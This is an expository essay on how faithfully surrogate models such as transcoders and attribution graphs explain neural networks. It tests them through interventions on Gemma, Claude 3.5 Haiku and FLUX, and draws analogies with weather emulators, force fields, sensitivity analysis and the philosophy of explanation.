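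Researchers drew attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorised passages, prompts they had written and sentences from the internet, and measured how much of the positive influence on the most likely token came from each layer. With single-layer transcoders, the cumulative influence grew steadily through the network. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the influence came from the first two layers. Different groups made the two sets of transcoders, so some of the contrast may come from how they were trained.

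Neither result shows that the circuits are wrong. A cross-layer transcoder should move features to earlier layers when the network repeats the same information, and this would produce the same pattern. To find out which has happened, a researcher has to break the connection between layers in the original network, as in the XOR example.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper suggests that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that correctly summarises work spread over several layers might also not resemble any single neuron.

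### Two explanations of one memorised word

The MIT License, a standard software licence, includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The researchers used single-layer transcoders to study how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell", and found two groups of features that contribute. One promotes any form of the word, such as "sold" or "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the network mostly uses general knowledge of grammar and legal text, with a few memorised corrections.

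The second group of features also works outside the licence. A language model wrote 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Suppressing the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to this group. Its graph also contained a feature for forms of "sell", but traced it mostly to features in the first two layers that identify individual tokens or are active all the time. A reader of that graph would conclude that the network had memorised the passage.

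Only the first explanation predicts that the network will keep the same grammatical form when it continues a similar list it has never seen. The test on the made-up licence supports this explanation, because the features influence the network's own output there. The researchers still allow that Gemma might use a shallow lookup for the licence, and that the single-layer transcoders might have added a step it doesn't take.

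### If the outputs never differ

When an earlier version of the study appeared online, one commenter wrote that unfaithfulness mattered to him only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs. He suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. Another commenter asked whether the circuit matters at all if a transcoder can reproduce the outputs everywhere.

Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that new inputs would be a useful test but said faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two programs can multiply any two numbers correctly by different methods. He added that researchers use a cross-layer transcoder to learn how the original model solved the task, so perfect reconstruction is not enough.

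The four-feature formula for $i$ supports his reply. It gives the same answer as the original network for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions, because over that range $i$ can be positive only if both XOR sums are positive, and then the two formulas reduce to the same expression. The table compares the two formulas.

| Input ($a, b, c, d$) | Original | Four-feature formula |
|---|---|---|
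| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, −0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5, −1.5, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1, with $e$ to $h$ deleted | 0 | 1 |

The commenter's test would have revealed a difference only on inputs outside the original range. Believing the wrong mechanism does no harm to someone who will only run the network within that range. But it would mislead someone who wants to edit the network, or to know which parts an answer depends on, because they would wrongly expect the deletion in the last row to do nothing. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the explanation has to predict the effects of changes inside the network. Testing such changes in large models is the most direct way to check a replacement model.

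### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A difference in mechanism often shows up in behaviour once the inputs change enough. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next closing bracket in sequences with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. The second attention layer does this by finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

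They simplified that layer's attention in three ways. First, they recorded the vectors from which the network computes its attention weights on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the few directions in which those vectors vary most. This is the same kind of surrogate as the engineer's ten temperature patterns. Second, they replaced each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones. Third, they put all the attention on the bracket that already received the most, which requires no data.

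The simplified network, with only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On patterns that had not appeared in training, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The four directions seem to capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and these are enough for familiar patterns. A researcher who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

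The third simplification, by contrast, made the network slightly more accurate on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the original is right about 75% of the time. The two agreed on all other sequences. On the deeper ones, the original gives some of its attention to the wrong brackets even when it gives the most to the right one, and the simplification removes that error. Anyone relying on the simplified network would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

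Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified networks' predictions matched the originals' more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest where the network had to repeat a name used earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that does this copying reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. Agreement was not visibly lower on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code already gives clues about which bracket comes next.

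Including unfamiliar examples in the data used to find the directions might help. But the method keeps the directions with the most variation, and a feature the network needs only in rare cases may vary too little to be kept. The tests covered only small networks and single components, so the size of the gap in a large model is unknown. Simplifying a whole circuit at once could well widen the gap.

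### Matching a network without what makes it accurate

A surrogate sometimes misses the part of a network that made the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

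| Model | $R^2$ on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.67 |

This should worry the car insurer who hoped to replace a machine-learning model with a linear imitation. The imitation can agree closely with the original and still predict claims less accurately than an ordinary linear model fitted directly to them. Some of the lost accuracy is specific to this network, though. If the network's errors were unrelated to the inputs, the two linear models would be the same, so the imitation must have copied systematic errors along with the useful patterns.

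In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using only districts in the middle 80% by income. The linear surrogate explained about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions for those districts, and almost the same share for the richest 10%. The surrogate predicted actual prices clearly worse than the network in the middle group, but better in the richest group. One therefore could not tell from this measure of fidelity which model to trust.

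Reported reconstruction errors for transcoders have the same limitation. The features of Haiku's transcoder could reproduce most of the model's activations but explain little of what Haiku can do and a much simpler model can't, if those abilities depend mostly on activity the transcoder fails to reproduce.

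## Testing the surrogate by intervening on the original

In the toy network with the XORs, the lookup-table transcoder agreed with the original on every input, and only deleting the intermediate results exposed the difference. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a large network whose mechanism nobody knows. They use the surrogate to predict what a change inside the network will do, make that change in the network, and compare the result with the prediction.

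### Predict, change, compare

A researcher can use the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt to see which later features and output tokens depend on a group of features, such as those for Texas. He might predict that removing the Texas features will make "Austin" less likely but hardly change the features for capitals. To test this, he runs Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same prompt and subtracts each Texas feature's contribution from Haiku's own MLP output at the token where the feature is active. A feature with an activation of 4, for example, contributes 4 times its decoder vector. Haiku computes everything after that point as usual, and he checks whether the features and the output changed as he predicted.

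Making the change in the local replacement model would be easier, but it would give no evidence about Haiku. Suppose the graph has an edge of 2 from a Texas feature to a later feature. Removing the Texas feature in that model lowers the later feature's input by 2, because that is how the researcher calculated the edge. The result would be the same whatever Haiku does. For this reason, *DifFRACT* removes features from the original image generator. At most, a test inside the surrogate can expose a mistake in drawing or pruning the graph.

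Ameisen and colleagues point out that some of the agreement is built in, even in the original network. They keep the attention patterns fixed during the test, as they do when they draw the graph, so removing a feature's decoder vector from the residual stream changes a later feature's input by nearly the same amount in both models. A direct edge is therefore almost certain to pass, even if it comes from a feature that Haiku doesn't use. Indirect effects are more informative. If the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, then a fall in C and in the word's probability after suppressing A is better evidence for the graph than a fall in B, because Haiku's own MLPs have to pass the effect on.

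### A weather model and a force field

Meteorologists have run a similar test on a learned surrogate for the atmosphere. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) tested whether Pangu-Weather, Huawei's neural network, had learned how the atmosphere works or only which patterns tend to follow which. They started it from steady, time-averaged conditions, which are smoother than any real day's weather and so unlike its training data. They then added one local disturbance and watched how its effects spread.

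They ran four experiments. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the nearby wind pattern that theory predicts, and large waves that travelled towards the poles. A disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic cyclones with fronts. When they altered only the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere, the winds came into balance with it over about six hours. A low-pressure system in the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it started deeper than about 5 hectopascals, but no hurricane formed when they removed all the moisture from the starting conditions. This last result is the most telling, because a network that had only learned to continue the shape of a young storm would probably not depend on moisture.

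Nobody can put the real atmosphere into an average state and heat one spot of it, so Hakim and Masanam had to judge the responses against established theory and known behaviour. This comparison shows that the patterns and rough timings are right, but it doesn't measure the error in any particular response. It also doesn't show that the model is valid for storms stronger than those in its training data. The networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong tropical cyclones still produced storms, but the storms were too weak. Hakim and Masanam recommend using the model to try out ideas quickly before running a physics-based model that takes more computation, so a wrong answer would do little harm.

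Chemists learned that a surrogate with a low average error can still fail at the task it was built for. To simulate a molecule, they compute the force on each atom, move every atom a tiny step, and repeat. Computing the forces from quantum mechanics is slow, so they often train a neural network, called a machine-learned force field, to predict them. They usually judge the network by its average error on arrangements of atoms it wasn't trained on.

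Fu, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forces are not Enough*, also ran simulations with several leading force fields on water, small organic molecules, a peptide and other materials. They checked whether the simulations reproduced properties that chemists care about, and how long each ran before something physically impossible happened, such as a bond stretching far beyond its normal length. Force error predicted these results poorly, and some force fields with low errors produced unstable simulations.

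The held-out arrangements come from an accurate simulation, so they don't include those that slightly wrong forces would produce. Simulating 100 picoseconds in steps of half a femtosecond takes 200,000 rounds of predictions. One bad prediction can move the atoms into an arrangement absent from the force-predicting network's training data, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. An intervention on a network can likewise take a transcoder outside its validation domain, and any mistake feeds into later layers.

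### Ameisen and colleagues' interventions

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku answers 36 + 59. In the graph, one group of features works out the last digit while others estimate the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the features for the last digit of the sum weakened and those for its size were mostly unaffected. Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. If so, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments therefore supported the separation into two pathways but contradicted this rule for the last digit.

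These interventions were coarse. The researchers usually changed a whole group of related features at once and checked only whether others rose or fell, not by how much. Removing a feature was often not enough to change the output, so their standard test reversed its activation, for example from 4 to −4, which is twice the change that removal makes. For one group with a single feature, they saw an effect on the output only after multiplying its activation by −5, which is six times the change that removal makes. They suspect that the features play the expected roles but capture the mechanism incompletely, so the rest of the network still does some of the computation. This may be right, but the confirmation still comes from activations that no text would produce.

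The choice of layers also favoured the graph. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers must choose a range of layers in which to alter its contribution. They hold the MLP outputs within that range at precomputed values, so the network responds to the change only in later layers. For each group, they tried several ranges and reported the one that reduced the output most. Suppose the graph were useless, and the change in each range were equally likely to raise or lower the output, independently of the others. With five ranges, the chance that at least one lowers it is 31 in 32. Neighbouring ranges probably have similar effects, so the real advantage is smaller, but it's hard to say by how much. Choosing the range on one set of prompts and testing it on another would remove the problem.

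The researchers also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the network's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output, summed over all its paths through the graph, predicted this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. They then compared each feature's influence on later features with how much those features actually changed when they removed it. The Spearman rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72.

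To see what that number allows, take five features that the graph ranks from 1 to 5. If their actual effects rank 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5, the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\,(4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)}{5\,(25 - 1)} = 0.7.$$

The feature the graph puts first ranks only third in the original model. So with a correlation of about 0.7, the graph is a good guide to which features are worth testing, but not to which one matters most. The correlation also doesn't show whether the graph predicts the size of an effect, or its direction, since the researchers compared absolute values.

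Their comparison of the local replacement model with the original network does cover direction and size. Among other changes to the 18-layer model, they altered an earlier feature and pushed the residual stream in a random direction or along a feature's encoder vector. Even one layer later, the two models' responses agreed only roughly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4. Larger transcoders reconstruct ordinary activations more accurately, but they matched the original network's responses no better and may have done slightly worse.

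As the discrepancies compounded over later layers, the direction of the surrogate's response gradually became less accurate, but its size could be far off. For example, a response that points in the right direction but is three times the true size has a cosine similarity of 1 with the true response, while its error relative to the squared size of the true response is $(3-1)^2 = 4$. The researchers suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size. The original network rescales its vectors as they grow, which limits the effect of a perturbation, and the local replacement model doesn't.

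These results suggest that the graph predicts the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. Many interesting claims are about these distant effects. For example, the path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" runs through much of the network, so the general scores aren't enough to support it, and the evidence has to come from interventions on that prompt.

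### Newer measurements on image generators

*DifFRACT* (June 2026) repeated the feature-to-feature test on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator that keeps the prompt and the picture in separate streams. Each graph explains one feature in one of these streams. In each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on the others, removed each one from the original generator at one position, and measured how the inputs to the other 29 changed. This gave 870 pairs of a predicted and an actual effect per graph. Ameisen and colleagues did not let attention respond to the change, but here it could, because the rest of the generator ran normally.

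The median Spearman correlation was 0.69 for image-stream features and 0.56 for text-stream features, and values for individual image-stream graphs ranged from 0.35 to 0.90. The median Pearson correlations, which depend on the sizes of the effects as well as their order, were higher, at 0.78 and 0.76, but a few very strong influences, which the graphs predicted well, dominate them. Among the weaker influences, two pairs with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in actual effect. The researchers later tested two other image generators, with 80 graphs each, and got median Spearman correlations of 0.64 and 0.57.

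The 870 pairs in a graph come from only 30 removals, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The 86 graphs are also not a random sample, since they come from the paper's case studies. The researchers kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. This is a milder kind of selection than keeping only the successes, but it may still favour features with clear, strong connections.

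The graphs that explained more did not predict the effects of interventions better. Features accounted for 84% of the input to the feature being explained in the text-stream graphs, but only 46% in the image-stream graphs, where error nodes supplied about 30%. Yet the image-stream graphs had higher correlations with the intervention results. This supports treating a high completeness or replacement score as only a weak reason to accept a graph.

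### Whether the graph was needed

An intervention can succeed for reasons unrelated to the graph, because suppressing several strongly active features will often change the output, however they are chosen. *DifFRACT* tested this with prompts that ask for an object in an unusual colour, such as a white stop sign, which FLUX tends to draw in red. Each condition suppressed the image feature for red and three other features, and only the method of choosing those three varied. An annotator who didn't know the condition judged 240 images for each, and the table gives the percentages.

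| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Red feature and the three most often active alongside it | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Red feature and three from the attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The three features from the graph did better than the red feature alone. But features that tend to be active alongside the red one produced the requested colour almost as often, and the 5.4-point difference was not statistically significant. The clearer advantage of the graph's features was that intervening on them destroyed fewer objects. On another version of FLUX they did better on both counts, with 82% against 63% for the requested colour among images that came out red without an intervention. A vision-language model judged those images, and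 it was more lenient than the annotator about partly recoloured objects.

Much of the rise from 36% to 82% could be achieved without the graph, so comparing the graph only with no intervention would have made the evidence for the circuit it describes look stronger than it was. All these interventions also multiplied activations by −80, so they show the effect of a very large change but little about how FLUX weighs the same features when it draws an ordinary stop sign.

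### When the original is closed

Intervening inside a network requires access to its internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial models. Outside researchers therefore often study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested how well one model can stand in for another in this way. The surrogate here is a different language model that was not trained to imitate the target. The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

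Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For each question they recorded the log-odds, which is the log of the model's probability for "yes" minus the log of its probability for "no". They then deleted one sentence and recorded the log-odds again. If the log-odds drop from 2.0 to 0.5, that sentence has an attribution of 1.5 in that model. This method requires the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which aren't available for Claude and GPT-5 models, so the researchers left them out.

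For every pair of models, the researchers fitted a straight line from one model's log-odds to the other's, and did the same for the attributions. The median $r^2$ over all pairs was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions, so the models agreed fairly well on the answers and much less on which sentences the answers depended on. When the researchers deleted single words instead of whole sentences, the median was 0.719 for the log-odds and 0.168 for the attributions.

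To judge the 0.451, they measured a floor and a ceiling. Shuffling the attributions gave an $r^2$ of 0.175, and remeasuring the same attributions five times gave at least 0.913. The models therefore agree more than the shuffled attributions do, but their disagreement is much larger than the measurement noise. Thousands of unrelated numbers would give an $r^2$ near zero, so the shuffle presumably kept some of the structure, such as which question each attribution came from. Both limits come from the sentence-level test, so they don't apply to the 0.168 for single words.

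Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes from pooling questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no. Suppose each model's log-odds average +1 on the first group and −1 on the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and that the two models' log-odds have a correlation of 0.65 within each group. The within-group $r^2$ is 0.42. Pooling the groups adds the distance between them to the shared variation, so the correlation becomes

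$$r = \frac{1^2 + 0.65 \times 1^2}{1^2 + 1^2} = 0.825,$$

and $r^2$ rises to 0.68. An actual pair, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, behaves in much the same way, with a pooled $r^2$ of 0.66 that drops to 0.42 and 0.35 within the groups. The attributions don't get this boost, because each one is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the distance between the groups cancels.

When Chlenski and colleagues grouped the questions by correct answer, the gap largely closed. The medians were 0.498 for the log-odds and 0.428 for the attributions on questions whose answer is yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 on questions whose answer is no. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the attributions agreed better than the log-odds, with 0.559 against 0.214 for yes and 0.508 against 0.197 for no. Chlenski and colleagues offer this comparison only as a diagnostic, because keeping only cases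 where both log-odds fall on the correct side leaves less variation for the models to agree on. The high pooled figure therefore mostly reflects both models answering correctly. It doesn't show that their confidence varies similarly from question to question, or that they use the same evidence.

The open models spread their attention over the text in very similar ways, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. But one model's attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences another model's answer depended on, with a median of 0.002. Matching attention in two open models is therefore poor evidence that they reason alike, because it has little to do with what drives their answers.

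A surrogate can still be useful on some questions. The researchers used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, Qwen named the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time. A user could select these questions without access to GPT-4o's internals, because the selection depends only on the surrogate. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the questions on which it predicted well.

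Deleting sentences changes a model's input, not its internal steps, so the study tests which parts of a text an answer depends on. It doesn't test whether a circuit found in an open model also exists in a closed one. It does make that harder to assume, because two models that often rely on different sentences are unlikely to share every step from the text to the answer, though they might well share some.

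### What thirty successes show

Suppose a researcher picks thirty interventions at random, predicts the result of each from the surrogate, and is right every time. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the interventions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that this result does not rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

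$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

So a surrogate that succeeds in all thirty trials could still fail almost one time in ten. One failure in the thirty would raise the limit to about 15%. The table gives the limit for other numbers of failure-free trials.

| Successes, with no failures | Failure rate up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

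The trials have to be independent. In one *DifFRACT* experiment, the researchers suppressed the features for "cat" only in the last two of the generator's four steps, by which point the graphs suggested that the text had little effect. The cat stayed in all 36 images, whereas suppressing the same features in the first two steps removed it from 72%. If the 36 images were independent, the true removal rate for the last two steps could be as high as 8%. But they come from 12 prompts with three random starting points each. If images from the same prompt always gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the limit would be 22%. The real limit probably lies between the two.

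The definition of success matters as much as the count. If the prediction is only that the logit will fall, the researcher needs to know how often it also falls after suppressing an equally active group of features that rank low in the graph. If it fell 90% of the time in that comparison, a useless graph would still produce thirty successes out of thirty about 4% of the time, and twenty out of twenty about 12% of the time. Another *DifFRACT* experiment included such a comparison. Suppressing the feature ranked as the main source for reflections blurred or removed the reflection in many images, while suppressing two features ranked far lower, at the same strength, left all 85 images unchanged.

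The limit of 9.5% also applies only to interventions drawn in the same way as the thirty. If the researcher drew them from short questions about geography and always removed the features completely, he has no estimate for code, for scrambled text, or for a slight reduction in the same features. A broader draw can still miss failures on rare prompts. Suppose 5% of the interventions in the pool involve unusual prompts, and the surrogate fails on all of these but works on the rest. Thirty random draws would include no unusual prompts about 21% of the time, and the researcher would then report no failures. If he cares about unusual prompts, he has to draw a separate sample from them.

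## Whether explaining the replacement explains the network

Thirty successful interventions would show that a replacement model predicts the original network well in similar cases. Someone could still object that the researcher has explained only the replacement, which is a different system. Engineers face the same objection when they use an emulator to find out which inputs most affect a simulator's output, but they mostly accept the practice.

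### Asking an emulator which inputs matter

An engineer rarely knows her simulator's inputs exactly. In sensitivity analysis she treats them as random, with a distribution that reflects her uncertainty, and asks how much of the variance in the output $Y$ comes from each one. Sobol indices are the usual measures. For input $X_i$ they are

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{var}\bigl(E[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{var}\bigl(E[Y \mid X_{-i}]\bigr)}{\operatorname{var}(Y)},$$

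where $X_{-i}$ means every input except $X_i$. The main-effect index $S_i$ is the share of the variance she can expect to remove by learning $X_i$. The total-effect index $S_{Ti}$ is the share that would remain if she learned everything else. The two differ when inputs act together. If an alarm sounds only when it detects both smoke and heat, and each is present half the time, independently of the other, then each has a main effect of 1/3 and a total effect of 2/3. The last third of the variance belongs to the combination.

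*Probabilistic sensitivity analysis of complex models* (Oakley and O'Hagan, 2004) points out that a large main effect doesn't prove that the simulator uses the input. Suppose a simulator returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. The total effect of $x_2$ is zero, but its main effect is 0.64 because $x_2$ is a good predictor of $x_1$.

Estimating these indices directly can take many thousands of simulator runs. Oakley and O'Hagan instead run the simulator a few hundred times, fit a Gaussian process emulator and calculate the indices from the emulator. A neural network with published weights is like a simulator in that nobody knows its output for an input until they run it.

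They tested the method on a function with 15 independent inputs whose true indices they could calculate. They used 250 runs. Other researchers told them that direct sampling would need 15,360 runs to reach a standard error of one percentage point. The table gives the main effects of four inputs as percentages of the variance.

| Input | True main effect | Estimate from the emulator |
|---|---|---|
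| $x_2$ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| $x_5$ | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| $x_7$ | 2.42 | 1.97 |
| $x_{12}$ | 13.57 | 13.25 |

The emulator correctly separated the five important inputs from the five minor ones and the five that hardly matter. But it put the third and fourth most important inputs in the wrong order, and its estimate for $x_2$ was five times too high, although the error was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method adds the emulator's uncertainty about an input's effect to the variation in the emulator's best guess, which raises the estimate even for an input that does almost nothing. This probably explains the overestimate for $x_2$.

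Oakley and O'Hagan also analysed a simulator of an oil reservoir with 40 uncertain inputs, using 101 runs. Three inputs accounted for about 94% of the variance in the pressure at one well. Nobody knew the true sensitivity indices this time, but an engineer could act on the result by measuring those three inputs more carefully. The analysis doesn't show how the inputs produce the pressure. Palar and colleagues consider the main drawback of emulators to be that they obscure the mechanism connecting inputs to responses. Engineers can accept the practice because they claim only to have found which inputs matter.

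### A surrogate that drops an input

Even that modest claim can go wrong if the surrogate leaves something out. Let the target be $y = x_1 + 0.3x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1, and let the surrogate be $\hat y = x_1$. The target's variance is $1 + 0.3^2 = 1.09$, and the surrogate's error, $0.3x_2$, has a variance of 0.09. So

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.09}{1.09} = 0.917.$$

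A sensitivity analysis of the surrogate gives $x_1$ all of the influence and $x_2$ none, while the true shares are 91.7% and 8.3%. Most people would still call the surrogate a good fit.

The fit does limit how large this mistake can be. If a surrogate ignores an input, any variation that the input causes in the target while the others stay fixed must appear in the surrogate's error, so the input's total effect can't exceed $1 - R^2$. Someone who knows only the surrogate and its $R^2$ can conclude that $x_2$ accounts for at most 8.3% of the variance, but not that it accounts for none. In this case it accounts for exactly 8.3%.

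For transcoders, this limit is often loose. The Qwen3-8B transcoders, for example, left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, so a part of the input that they don't use could account for that much of it.

An effect can also be large even if it accounts for little of the variance. Suppose an output has a variance of 1, except that it jumps by 5 whenever a certain phrase appears, in one input out of a thousand. The phrase accounts for 2.4% of the total variance. A surrogate that ignored the phrase could still have an $R^2$ of 0.976, but it would be wrong by five standard deviations on the inputs that contain it. That error may be acceptable to an engineer deciding what to measure next, but not to someone checking a network for hidden triggers.

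### Explanations that must be wrong

Critics of explainable AI (methods for making machine-learning models understandable to people) object to approximation more generally. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *SIDEs* (2024), quotes her claim that explanations of such models "must be wrong". The reasoning is that if a simple model agreed with the black box on every input, it could replace the black box, so a simple model used only as an explanation must disagree with it on some inputs.

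That much is true. The surrogate $\hat y = x_1$, for example, is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero. But an explanation that is wrong somewhere can still be right about the case or question at hand, and it is still true that $x_1$ matters much more than $x_2$. The argument also relies on errors in the outputs, which are the wrong thing to check when the claim is about internal steps. The lookup-table transcoder for the XOR network matched every output but misdescribed how the network worked. Conversely, a surrogate could follow the right steps and make small errors in each.

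Rudin's advice is to use an interpretable model in the first place. This works for the car insurer if a linear model predicts claims nearly as well as the black box. For language models, nobody has an interpretable alternative of comparable ability, so following her advice would mean keeping language models out of high-stakes decisions. That may be the right policy in a courtroom, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to believe about a network that people already use.

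### Truth and understanding

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from the requirement that an explanation be true, which philosophers call factivity. Without this requirement, phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things release, would count as an explanation of fire. He argues that explanations of opaque models usually can't meet the requirement. Knowing a deep network's weights, structure and training data isn't enough to trace a decision to particular causal paths through its hidden layers, and the random choices made during training add to the difficulty.

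The point about randomness seems weak. Chance affects which network training produces, but the weights are then fixed, and the same prompt gives the same logits apart from rounding. The point about causal paths was fair for large networks in 2019, and researchers have since made some progress on it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and "Austin" becomes less likely, they learn something true about a path through Haiku's own layers. The finding is coarse and covers only one prompt, but it satisfies factivity.

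Páez himself accepts approximate explanations. He proposes that explainable AI should aim at understanding, which he thinks needn't rest entirely on truths, and concludes that approximation models are the best way to understand an opaque model as a whole. He draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls the useful idealizations of science "felicitous falsehoods". Others think that aiming at understanding doesn't solve the problem. Kareem Khalifa, for instance, holds that philosophers can say whatever they want to say about scientific understanding in terms of explanation. If so, a false explanation can't give understanding either. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, cite Juan Durán for the view that current methods don't produce genuine explanations.

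The most usable position is a compromise that Páez describes, in which only an explanation's central propositions have to be true. For the Dallas prompt, the central proposition is that Haiku identifies the state as a step toward finding the capital. The number of Texas features and the exact weights of the edges between them are peripheral, and the graph could have them wrong without misleading anyone much. The XOR network's lookup table doesn't meet this standard, because its central proposition is false.

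Planetary astronomy shows why prediction must be distinguished from understanding. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) compares Newtonian mechanics with the models of Ptolemy and Copernicus, which used epicycles, circles that move along other circles. All these theories are strictly false. The epicycles predicted the planets' positions very well but gave little understanding of why the planets move as they do, while Newton's theory remained valid far outside the domain it was made for. The paper concludes that understanding requires asking counterfactual questions as well as predicting unseen data. An astronomer can't use epicycles to work out what would happen if Jupiter were twice as heavy, because the epicycle models have no term for mass.

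### Which distortions matter

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare methods such as LIME to scientific models and say that most of these methods produce accounts that are "locally reliable but globally misleading". An expert who knows where a model breaks down can use it to answer what-if questions, but a loan applicant given the same model as an explanation can't tell where it stops being reliable. The researchers observe that the field mostly avoids testing its approximations or describing the domain in which they hold.

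They borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A model's positive analogies are the properties known to match the target, its negative analogies are those known not to match, and its neutral analogies are those not yet settled. For the graph of the Dallas prompt, the activations on the unaltered prompt are a positive analogy, although the error terms guarantee that match. The fixed attention patterns are a negative analogy, because Haiku would recompute its attention if something changed. Most of the edges are neutral. An intervention on Haiku moves an edge into one of the other two groups, so the classification records what the researcher knows so far. It doesn't show whether the remaining neutral edges are likely to be right.

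Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) gives a more positive defence. He argues that methods like LIME work much like idealized scientific models, which distort on purpose. According to his conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022), a good explanation puts the people concerned in a position to understand why the system made a decision. He holds that a surrogate can do this without being perfectly faithful to the system or computing in a similar way. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier supports him, because it exposed the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words such as "Posting" even though the classifier may be nothing like a weighted sum of a few words.

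The defence needs a way to exclude bad distortions, and Sullivan's *SIDEs* contrasts an acceptable distortion with a bad one. The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but chemists use the law all the time. In 2021 RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built a model of the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing, the model let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 kilometres but nitrogen from farms much further. Modellers later removed this simplification because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

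Both models make false assumptions. One difference is that chemists know when the ideal gas law's assumptions matter. The van der Waals equation corrects for both of them. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law's pressure is within half a percent of the van der Waals value in 25 litres, but about 25% too high in half a litre.

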